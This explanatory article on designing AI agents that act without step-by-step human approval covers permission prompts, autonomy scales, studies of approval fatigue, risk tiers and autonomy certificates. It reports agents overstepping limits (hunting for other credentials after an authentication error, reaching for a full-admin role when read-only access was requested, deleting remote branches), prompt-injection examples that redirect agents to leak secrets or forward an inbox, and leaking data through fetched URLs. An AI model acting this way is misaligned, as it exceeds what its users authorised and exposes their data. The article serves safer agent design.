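# How to design AI systems that act without human approval at every step

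## What does it mean for an AI system to act without step-by-step approval?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and taking actions through tools. It can edit files, send email or make a payment, then check the result and decide what to do next, whereas a language model without tools can only write a reply. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes agents as planning, deciding and acting with some independence, over multiple steps, towards a goal that a user sets. There is no consensus definition, but this description covers most uses of the word.

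In the most cautious arrangement, a person approves each action before it happens. A coding agent, for example, proposes a command and runs it only if the user clicks yes. Engineers call this request a permission prompt. An agent acts without step-by-step approval when it takes at least some actions without asking first. This definition doesn't specify which actions those are, who reviews them afterwards or who can interrupt. The practice is now common. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used permission prompts by default until August 2026. Anthropic then made an automated check the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, partly so that users could leave the agent running for hours (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

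### The agent loop

A language model takes in text, puts out text and stops. It keeps no memory from one run to the next. To make it act, engineers surround it with ordinary software called a harness, which runs the model in a loop, carries out its requests and enforces rules. A request to do something outside the model, such as running a command, is a tool call. According to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, the model can express the intent to call a tool, but only the harness can execute the call.

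Anthropic illustrates the loop with an example in its developer documentation. A programmer asks Claude Code to fix the failing tests in a file named auth.ts. The harness sends the model that request, along with descriptions of the available tools and any standing instructions. The model outputs a tool call to run the project's tests, which is only text in a fixed format until the harness runs the command. The harness runs it and returns the output, which shows three failures. The model then outputs tool calls to read the code and its tests, and the harness returns the contents of both files. Next, the model outputs tool calls to change the code and run the tests again. The harness does both and returns the result, which shows that all three tests pass. Finally, the model tells the user that it has fixed the bug. That message contains no tool call, so the harness ends the loop.

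Any approval has to happen after the model requests a command and before the harness runs it. The harness can run the command at once, show the user a permission prompt, send the request to an automated check, or refuse. After a refusal, the model receives a rejection message in place of the result, and typically it tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. The harness can also limit the whole run. A cap of two passes would have ended the job above before the model changed any code. A system's fallback state is the condition it moves to when it cannot safely continue. In this case, the run stops with an error, and the developer can resume the session later.

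Real jobs are longer. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and notes that a model might make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to the user. (The two companies count differently. Anthropic counts four "turns" in the example, one for each pass through the model; by Bolin's usage the whole job is a single turn, from the user's message to the final reply.)

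Since the model remembers nothing between passes, the harness resends the history each time, and the text grows. When the text nears the model's input limit, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a session may be lost in this process. A user who typed "leave the live database alone" at 9 a.m. therefore cannot assume that the model still receives those words at noon. Anthropic advises putting lasting rules in a file that the harness sends with every request. A rule in the harness's code is safer still, because it applies regardless of what text the model receives.

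A run's trajectory is the whole sequence of steps in it, and its outcome is the state of the world once the run is over. Anthropic's engineers give the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight, when what matters is whether the database contains a reservation. Without the view of the trajectory that approving every step provides, a person has only that closing message unless they read the record or check the result themselves.

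### Capability, action space and autonomy

An agent's autonomy is how far it decides and acts without a person's involvement. Autonomy differs from action space, which is everything an agent can do given its tools and permissions, and from capability, which is how well it performs the tasks people give it. Suppose two agents run on the same model. The first can only read a company's sales records, but it works alone all night and leaves a report in the morning. The second can delete the sales database, but its harness runs no command that changes data until an administrator agrees. The first agent has more autonomy and the second has a larger action space, though they may be equally capable.

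Developers set action space and autonomy with different controls. According to IMDA, action space depends mainly on which systems an agent's tools can reach, and whether the agent can write to those systems or only read from them. An agent whose tools work only in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain a program's effects, has a narrow action space. An agent that operates a computer's screen and browser directly has a wide one, because it can do nearly anything a person at that computer could do. The security rule of least privilege limits action space by giving a system only the access its task needs. Autonomy depends on the agent's instructions and on how much people are involved. Even if nobody is watching, an agent that follows a detailed written procedure has far fewer decisions to make than one left to use its own judgement.

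Some actions that look like reading can also send data out. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Anthropic's engineers tested their automated check on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, some of which put credentials in web addresses. Fetching a web page sends its address to whoever runs the site, so an agent that can see secrets and fetch arbitrary pages can leak those secrets without a tool that is obviously for sending. The night-shift agent above is safe in this respect only because it can reach nothing beyond the sales records.

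Terminology varies between authors. IMDA lists "capabilities" as another name for action space. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses "agency" for something close to it, the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which an agent's tools can widen or restrict. In the paper's example, an agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day with only a calculator has high autonomy but low agency.

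### In, on and out of the loop

The most common terms for how involved a person is in a system's actions are also used for weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing on US policy for members of Congress, gives three. A weapon with a human "in the loop" is semi-autonomous. A weapon with a human "on the loop" engages targets by itself while operators monitor it and can halt it. A weapon with the human "out of the loop" selects and engages targets with no further intervention once someone has activated it. According to the primer, these categories depend mainly on the operator's role and hardly at all on how sophisticated the technology is.

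With software agents, a person in the loop answers a permission prompt before an action runs, a person on the loop watches the work and can interrupt it, and a person out of the loop finds out afterwards, if at all. One run can contain all three. For example, a developer can set Claude Code to read files without asking but to ask before it runs commands. The same user is then in the loop for commands and, if they aren't watching, out of the loop for file reads. It therefore makes more sense to apply these labels to each kind of action than to a whole product.

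Engineers were grading automation in this way long before language models existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied people who steered underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and later writers took up the scale of automation that came out of that work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A single scale was too coarse for their purpose, so they split a system's work into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action) and gave each its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. A coding agent that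 reads the files and diagnoses the bug by itself but waits for a person to choose the fix is highly automatic on the first two functions and manual on the third, a difference that a single number would not show.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues, at the University of Washington, return to a single scale and define each level by what the user still has to do. To show how the levels differ, they keep the model, the computer, the tools (web browsing, code execution, document writing and screen control) and the request the same throughout. The request is to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

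| The user's role | What the agent does with the request | What control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (level 1) | Suggests search terms, summarises a report or completes some code as the user works | Full control: the user plans the work, and the agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves a suggestion |
| Collaborator (level 2) | Drafts a plan, then does its share while the user does the rest | The user edits the plan and the agent's work directly, and can take over at any time |
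| Consultant (level 3) | Plans and carries out the research, asking which literature to explore and whether its references are reliable | The user comments, requests changes and can pause the run, but may have no way to take over or edit the output |
| Approver (level 4) | Works alone, chooses the datasets and a report format, and stops for a login, a failure or a consequential step | The user says beforehand which actions need approval, and answers when the agent stops |
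| Observer (level 5) | Delivers a finished report, working around every obstacle by itself | The user can read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch |

An oversight point is a defined moment at which a person can approve, reject, correct or stop the work. Further down the table, there are fewer oversight points and the person can do less at each one. By level 4, nearly all of them are escalations, in which the agent hands a decision to a person because a preset condition, such as high risk or uncertainty, is met.

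Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, though many people treat it as an automatic result of better models. They compare five versions of a research agent, holding everything but autonomy constant. A highly capable agent can consult its user before every action if its developers build it that way, and a mediocre one can run alone on a simple, well-defined task. The five versions are sketches rather than experiments, so they establish only that developers have this choice. The paper has no data on which version would produce the best report. Feng and colleagues also propose that outside bodies issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run.

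"Approver" names the second-highest level of autonomy, where the agent stops only for obstacles and consequential actions, although the word suggests someone who approves every command. IMDA adapted the scale into four levels. At the lowest, the human reviews and approves every action, which is step-by-step approval, and the other three levels are all ways of doing without it. The term "observer" can also be misleading. An observer who watches the log and is ready to switch the agent off is on the loop in the military sense, but if nobody reads the log, people are out of the loop even though the off-switch is still available.

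A higher level also does not always mean more danger. Feng and colleagues argue that an agent that needs a user's approval to earn money poses similar risks to one that earns it entirely by itself, if the approval is a single click. The user may also be another AI agent, because they define a user as whoever issues the initial request. A system could therefore meet the description of level 4 with no person approving anything.

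The paper separates autonomy from capability, but that distinction is harder to maintain in its proposed test. The test runs an agent on a set of tasks with no help, then adds user involvement round by round until the agent passes, and assigns a level according to how much help it needed. An agent that passes alone counts as level 5. Yet a strong agent whose developers had told it to consult the user at every step might well pass alone too, and by the paper's own definition it belongs at a much lower level. The test seems to measure how little help an agent can manage with, which is closer to capability. The harness and instructions show more directly how much autonomy the developer chose.

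### Four causes of dangerous actions

When nobody approves each step, an AI system can take a bad action before anyone notices. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons for bad actions.

The first is the overeager action, which an agent takes in good faith to serve the user's goal but which goes beyond what the user authorised. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, an agent hit an authentication error and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other credentials to use. In a more recent case, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. Anthropic says its automated check caught this attempt.

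In an honest mistake, by contrast, the agent misjudges what its action will affect. For example, it may mistake a shared resource for a test copy, or someone else's branch of the code for its own. Overeagerness and honest mistakes can be hard to tell apart in practice. Anthropic's log includes an agent that deleted branches on a remote server after misinterpreting an instruction. The company classifies this as overeagerness, but it could equally count as a mistake.

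The third cause is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, file or other content that the agent reads, and these redirect it from the user's task to the attacker's. A file might contain an instruction to post the project's secret settings to a web address "for validation". The last possible cause is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice at the time, although it evaluated every model for it before release.

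A designer has to distinguish these four problems because a measure that works against one may do little about another. Clearer instructions and an easy way for the model to ask questions should reduce overeager actions, and better information about what is shared and what is disposable should reduce mistakes. Neither measure removes an attacker's text from a web page, though software can screen that text before the model reads it. A defence against a model with its own goal cannot rely on the model's account of what it is doing.

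Anthropic points out that blocking the action works in all four cases, because a blocked deletion deletes nothing, whatever the motive. It is difficult, however, to recognise which actions to block. Engineers measure a check's errors by its false negative rate, the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless actions it blocks. Lowering one usually raises the other. A check that blocked every action would have a false negative rate of zero, but it would also stop the agent from running the tests.

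## Why not have a person approve every action?

A person who answers permission prompts will, like any other check on an agent, miss some harmful actions. Asking for approval at every step only protects anyone if the user rejects the rare command that would do damage.

### An experiment with a planted command

Anthropic measured how often people reject a dangerous command. Through a research vendor, it paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

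Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The other 910 (about 86%) approved commands they should have refused. Anthropic's automated check, in which a second model reviews a tool call before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only 6 that testers had refused.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
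| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding these testers to the check would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, for a total of 943. The testers weren't catching a different kind of danger either, since they refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked and 5% of those it missed.

Testers also refused dangerous commands less often later in a session. They refused about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the most obvious explanation, but differences between testers could also explain the drop, because each tester saw only one dangerous command and Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose at random when that command appeared. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve commands from the start.

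There are other reasons to treat these figures with caution. Anthropic sells the product that contains the check, and it published the figures in the post announcing that the check would become the default. The testers had none of their own code at stake, and a developer who sees the name of a live database in a prompt might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual. The experiment covered only prompts to approve a single command, and Anthropic gives no false positive rate from the experiment for either the testers or the check.

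The gap would remain large even if developers refused dangerous commands three times as often in their own projects, because they would still miss about 59% of them. Simon Willison, a programmer who had predicted a disaster in coding-agent security for 2026, agreed on his blog the next day that the check was better than constant requests for approval. But he pointed out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

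### What approval rates show

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. An earlier Anthropic post put the figure at 93%. These rates don't by themselves show that nobody reads the prompts, though people often cite them as evidence of that. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a flawless reviewer who refused only dangerous commands would approve 99.9% of prompts, and someone who never read them would approve 100%. Users reject 3%, which is more than the flawless reviewer would, presumably because they also refuse harmless commands they don't want. To find out whether people are paying attention, a researcher has to plant something that an attentive person would refuse, as the experiment did.

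Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, but only 3% of single permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That may be right, but a plan also contains many choices, which gives users more to disagree with. For example, a user might reject a plan because they would have fixed a bug differently.

Settings files are better evidence, because they record people turning the prompts off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, which is nearly the same, since a Python script can delete files or send data just as easily. (It doesn't specify whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules.) About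 62% had either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Some of these users may have good reasons, such as working in a sandbox where little can go wrong, but a company that relies on step-by-step approval can't assume its developers have left it on.

Other researchers have found the same habit in smaller groups. The 16 agent users in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) answered questions about permission prompts before testing a new permission system. Only 3 said they read the requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make them go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had turned on automatic approval, often called "YOLO mode".

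These approvals are poor evidence of what users want. Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that people may keep approving actions because they are tired or under pressure to deliver, even though their trust in the agent has not grown. A tool that learned its permissions from past approvals could therefore give the agent more access when its user is paying the least attention.

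### Why people stop checking

After enough prompts, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem engineers call approval fatigue. Psychologists studying pilots and plant operators described related problems decades ago.

Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) argues that automation takes over the routine work that keeps its human supervisors in practice, yet leaves them to step in when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this argument to AI agents. As a system does more, its operator's skills and knowledge of the situation decay, so the operator is least prepared to step in when it matters most. For example, a developer who has spent a month approving an agent's deployment scripts may not remember which database a script touches, but probably would after writing it by hand.

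Two other effects need less time to develop. Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a system less closely once it has proved reliable. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research on both in 2010 and found that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, affects experts as well as novices, and persists despite simple practice. Permission prompts strongly encourage both effects. They interrupt someone who is usually busy with something else, the commands are nearly always harmless, and each prompt amounts to a recommendation to run the command.

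Much of this behaviour is reasonable from the user's point of view. Reading 300 requests at ten seconds each takes 50 minutes, and on most days the user finds nothing wrong. A user who read them all would lose much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

Reading carefully may not be enough either, because a prompt typically shows a command and leaves the user to work out its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in that script, and the prompt doesn't show that code. The same study counts 31 reports in which an uninformative prompt contributed to the problem. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products are a raw command on a single line, which gives the reviewer less information than any other common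 format.

### Studies of people supervising agents

Only Anthropic's experiment planted a dangerous command in a permission prompt, but several independent studies have watched people supervise agents in other ways.

In a laboratory study, *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a coding agent and six short programming tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't reveal. In one, for example, the code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

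In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the compulsory checks, but what they did was often too general to help, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the billing defect, because the balance should have been zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of a defect but didn't realise what it meant.

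The study also hints that people become complacent after seeing the agent succeed. When a hidden defect came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. This fits what one person told the researchers in an earlier interview: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." But the second group had only six people, so the result is only suggestive.

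These defects were subtler than a clearly dangerous command, and the participants were judging finished code. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to everyday supervision. Their agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser, lists its steps, and asks for approval before doing anything irreversible. Twelve employees of a large technology company used it for three jobs at once. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to put a pizza in an online basket, 5 of 10 attempts to collect recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the participant read and believed the agent's log, which recorded three added items, but the basket contained two.

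The researchers then designed a better display, which showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on another twelve people. These participants found errors faster, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The groups were so small that the study could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy. The added confidence is still worrying, because a user who feels sure has less reason to check again.

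Practising developers describe similar habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 of them about seven types of action, including reading secret files and running destructive commands. 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that is not statistically significant.

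Of the survey respondents who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The respondents were volunteers reporting their own behaviour, and the survey can't show cause and effect. But it casts doubt on the idea that warning developers about incidents will make them read the prompts.

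*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports more encouraging results. In the study, 22 people faced web pages designed to manipulate them, for instance with a box already ticked to share their data. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised eight more by watching recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, which they could pause or reject. Supervisors avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone on 10 of the 16 tasks, equally often on 4 and less often on 2. With the pre-ticked box, 80% of supervisors avoided the manipulation, compared with 33% of people working alone.

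Some of this result is due to Operator, which in an earlier test avoided many of the traps by itself and stopped to ask its user about others. Supervising the agent also narrowed people's attention to the path it was taking and made them less aware of the manipulative designs around it. The study is good evidence that a person and a cautious agent can do better than the person alone, but not that the person reliably catches the agent's mistakes.

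In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four oversight arrangements. The arrangement affected how many problematic actions users encountered more reliably than it affected whether users corrected them. Users encountered fewer problematic actions in arrangements where they dealt with a plan, but they were not correspondingly better at stopping the ones they did encounter.

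### When careful review still helps

Human review can still be useful. Anthropic still tells users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In its earlier post, it conceded that switching to the automated check is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The 13.6% refusal rate describes ordinary testers partway through a run of prompts, so it doesn't measure how well an expert would do with ten minutes to make one important decision.

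Other studies suggest what helps reviewers catch problems. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but these groups had only seven and six people. Prior experience with agents made no difference. After seeing their results from the first three tasks, participants increased the share of hidden defects they fixed from 28% to 51%, though practice may account for part of the improvement. They didn't check more often in the second round, but their checks were better targeted. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of code changes were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to live systems without close review.

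Review seems to work better when the reviewer has time, knows the system, has some reason to be suspicious, and can see what the action would change. A developer can review a few decisions a day this way, but not three hundred. Mitchell and colleagues propose deliberately adding friction at important moments, rotating reviewers, and having them practice doing the work unaided. These ideas from earlier research on automation are sensible, but the position paper doesn't test them on agents.

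High stakes alone don't make people review actions carefully. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 developers worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action, they reported approving without close review more often than other developers did. A team that wants someone to read the approval prompt for a production deployment carefully will probably have to remove most of the other prompts first, because a person who has already clicked yes two hundred times that day may do so again without reading.

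## How much freedom should a given task get?

If people can carefully review only a few decisions a day, a designer has to choose which tasks an agent may do without human review. The designer should choose before building anything, because the task may not need an agent.

### Whether to use an agent

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security teams, compares three ways of processing invoices. An employee checks each invoice against the purchase order and asks someone about any that look odd. Conventional software applies fixed rules and stops when an invoice doesn't fit them. An agent can read the correspondence around an invoice and carry on when information is missing.

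Suppose the company's subscription to its document-signing software is about to lapse, which would hold up the invoices. The employee recognises that renewing it is a new commitment and refers the decision to a manager. The conventional software stops, since no rule covers the case. The agent may renew the subscription because that helps get the invoices processed. The vendor and the amount may be within its limits, but nobody asked it to sign a contract.

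An agent can handle cases its developers didn't foresee, which makes it both useful and risky. If every invoice arrives in one format and matches an order, a fixed program does the job and an agent only adds risk. IMDA advises that fixed workflows suit some tasks better, and notes that most agents in companies are already combined with them. For example, an agent might read a messy letter and extract the amount due, while ordinary software decides whether to pay.

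### What raises the risk

If an agent seems worthwhile, the designer needs to estimate how much harm it could do and how likely that harm is. IMDA lists factors for each.

Impact depends first on how much error the work can tolerate. A mistake in an internal meeting summary is a nuisance, but a mistake in a bank transfer can send money to a stranger. Impact is also higher if the agent can read personal or confidential data, especially if it keeps that data in memory between sessions. It also rises if the agent can change records as well as read them, and if the changes are hard to reverse. An agent can rebook a meeting it scheduled for the wrong day, but it can't take back an email it sent to a customer.

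The likelihood of failure rises with the number of steps in a task and the judgement each one takes. Picking out action points from a transcript is easier than applying a subtle data-sharing policy to requests from outside. Exposure to untrusted content also raises the likelihood, because an agent that reads the open web is more vulnerable to prompt injection than one that reads only documents maintained by trusted staff. Agents that hand work to one another can also fail in ways that tests of each agent alone wouldn't reveal.

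IMDA counts autonomy as a factor in likelihood, since an agent that chooses its own steps is less predictable than one that follows a procedure. This makes the assessment slightly circular, because the designer is using it to decide how much autonomy to allow. The designer therefore has to score the task at a proposed level of autonomy and score it again if that level changes.

The designer needs to estimate both how often an agent will fail and how much damage a failure would do. An agent that makes a one-dollar mistake in 5% of cases costs five cents per case on average, while one that loses $50,000 in one case out of 10,000 costs five dollars. The designer also needs to know the worst case when a single failure could ruin a company or injure someone, because an average is a poor guide to that risk. OpenAI suggests asking for the "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome an agent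 can bring about before someone or something else makes an independent decision. If an agent can draft replies to customers but can't send them, someone or something else decides whether each email goes out. But the agent could still leak customer records it has already read by another route.

### How one company sorted its IT tickets

Dayos, a business automation company based in Singapore, did a short version of this assessment for its own IT help desk. IMDA published the case, using the company's own figures. Dayos replaced its ticketing system with an agent that reads every internal request and either resolves it or passes it to a person. Before launch, the company scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review the work at each step. It then used the scores to sort the ticket types into three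 tiers.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | Proposes a solution, adjusts it until the user is satisfied and closes the ticket, with no engineer involved |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Updates to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Checks logs, finds the probable cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve before it runs |
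| 3: high severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Production deployments, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

The agent records its reasoning and a confidence score for every tier 1 action, and a reviewer audits a cross-section of these records biweekly. Dayos accepts the delay before review because it considers every tier 1 action reversible. It plans to reconsider some tier 3 actions if better safeguards prove effective in real use.

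The scheme reserves engineers' attention for the 40% of tickets where a mistake would be hardest to repair. But some of the tier 1 choices look questionable. A password can be reset again, but if an impostor requested the first reset, whatever they read in the meantime stays exposed. Asking the user to confirm wouldn't help, because the impostor would confirm. Access requests raise the same problem, and it isn't obvious how they differ from the permission changes in tier 3. A designer who copies the scheme should check whether an action's consequences are reversible, as well as the action itself.

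The agent also judges how urgent and complex each incoming ticket is, so if it misreads one, it could choose a route with too little review. Dayos reports that retiring the old system took 45 days and that the change saves $121,000 a year in licences. It gives no error rates, so readers can't judge whether the tiers are set correctly.

### Trading action space against autonomy

A task that is too risky to run unattended may become acceptable if designers limit what the agent can do. Safin and Balta (2026) argue in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* that designers should set an agent's autonomy together with its action space, which they call "agency". The more an agent does alone, the fewer chances people have to correct it, so it should have only the powers it can use reliably without correction. If the job requires wider powers, people should be more involved.

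Designers can use six tactics to give a system more or less freedom. Three of them change autonomy. A checkpoint pauses the work at a fixed step every time, escalation pauses it only when the agent judges that it shouldn't continue alone, and delegation gives a person's step to another agent. The other three change the action space. Designers can add or remove tools, restrict what a tool will accept, or make the agent write to a draft that takes effect only when someone commits it.

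Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy content, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. Meta's imaginary Email-Bot has all three, because it reads incoming mail, searches the user's private inbox and sends replies. A spam message with hidden instructions could make the bot forward the whole inbox to an attacker.

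The same bot can satisfy the rule in different ways. One version reads mail from anyone, but a person checks each draft before the bot sends it. Another reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends, and replies by itself. The second version can do less but asks for approval less often. It is safe from the spam message because it never reads that message, while the first version is safe only if the person actually reads the drafts. Meta warns that the rule targets the worst results of prompt injection and doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes, so the second version could still send a friend the wrong attachment.

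Safin and Balta describe a similar choice in a public-sector organisation. Its agent reads incoming documents, decides which department should handle each one, writes a summary and forwards it by email. The designers blocked the agent from changing any records outside this job. They considered having an expert approve every item before dispatch, but left this step out of the production version once the classifier became more accurate. The agent now forwards items itself unless the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold, in which case an expert decides. A misdirected item still reaches a person, who can notice the error.

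The reasoning is sound, but Safin and Balta report neither the classifier's accuracy nor the threshold. They acknowledge that their chart of acceptable combinations is a sketch, so readers can't use it to determine how much extra autonomy a given restriction justifies.

### Widening autonomy on evidence

The initial level of freedom needn't be permanent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers relax approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". It is hard to decide what counts as demonstrating reliability.

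Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose an explicit rule, which applies to each of an agent's skills separately. After each batch of outputs, the system calculates the correction rate, which is the number of outputs a person corrected divided by the number in the batch. The agent moves up a tier only if it meets these conditions:

- The correction rate is lower than it was three batches earlier.
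- The rate is no higher than a fixed ceiling.
- If there is an automatic quality scorer, enough of the batch passes it.
- A person authorises the promotion.

Suppose each batch has 50 outputs and the ceiling on the correction rate is 4%. If reviewers corrected six outputs three batches ago (12%) and one in the latest batch (2%), the agent meets the first two conditions. If the rate later exceeds a separate limit, the system demotes the agent without waiting for a person.

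Read literally, the rule never promotes an agent that needed no corrections from the start, because its correction rate can't fall. More seriously, as Weber and Taneja acknowledge, a low correction rate may only mean that the reviewer has stopped checking. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers who had seen many prompts refused fewer dangerous ones. Under this rule, a similar decline would help the agent get promoted. Weber and Taneja recommend planting occasional errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Their small pilot used a language model to score output quality and didn't test the promotion rule.

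The evidence for giving an agent more freedom also has to cover what it will newly be allowed to do. Under the policy in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), any change that lets an agent do something consequential that it couldn't do before requires a fresh assessment, and old observations don't automatically carry over. For example, an agent that has handled $50 refunds well may never have met the kind of fraud that $5,000 refunds attract. The amount of evidence matters too, because even after 100 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could be almost 3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). A month without failures is therefore weak evidence about rare disasters.

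*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) reports on a system of agents that diagnose and repair faults in a large cloud provider's network. The agents gain authority by sustaining good results on measures such as success rate, unnecessary actions and human overrides. If failures in one category of fault pass a limit, the agents lose authority for that category. If failures rise across categories, the whole system can fall back to only giving advice.

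Malik, who works for Microsoft's cloud networking division, reports that the system resolves over 90% of well-understood faults without human involvement and makes unnecessary repairs in under 5% of cases, none of which visibly affected customers. These results from real use are encouraging, but Malik doesn't give the number of faults or the thresholds for promotion, so other companies can't tell how much evidence was enough.

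### Autonomy certificates

In these examples, the organisation that gains from more autonomy also decides whether the agent has earned it. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates that would rely on an outside judge. This could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the AI model evaluator METR, or a private company.

The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The outside body would then run private tests and issue a certificate if the results agreed with the case. Each certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. A developer who gave the agent a new tool for editing a database would have to renew the certificate, although minor updates could go through faster.

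The outside body would find an agent's level using Feng and colleagues' test of how little help the agent needs. Evaluators could save money by starting at the level they expect. But a certificate is supposed to cap what an agent does alone, so a better test would check whether the agent stops where it should, even when carrying on would finish the job. The certificate also wouldn't cover how the user behaves. If the user of an agent certified at level 4 approves everything without reading it, the agent is in effect running at level 5.

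### Should any agent be fully autonomous?

Feng and colleagues expect the risks of level 5 to outweigh the benefits in most cases. They allow for exceptions, such as an agent confined to a sandbox, or work so complex that a user's involvement would introduce errors.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* against building any fully autonomous agent, which they define as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. They reviewed research and product descriptions and considered how autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits, such as efficiency, can grow with autonomy. But errors also compound over many steps, actions that are safe individually can combine harmfully, and an agent that writes new code may get around a guardrail in a way its developers didn't anticipate.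 They find no clear benefit that requires full autonomy, and conclude that people should always keep some control.

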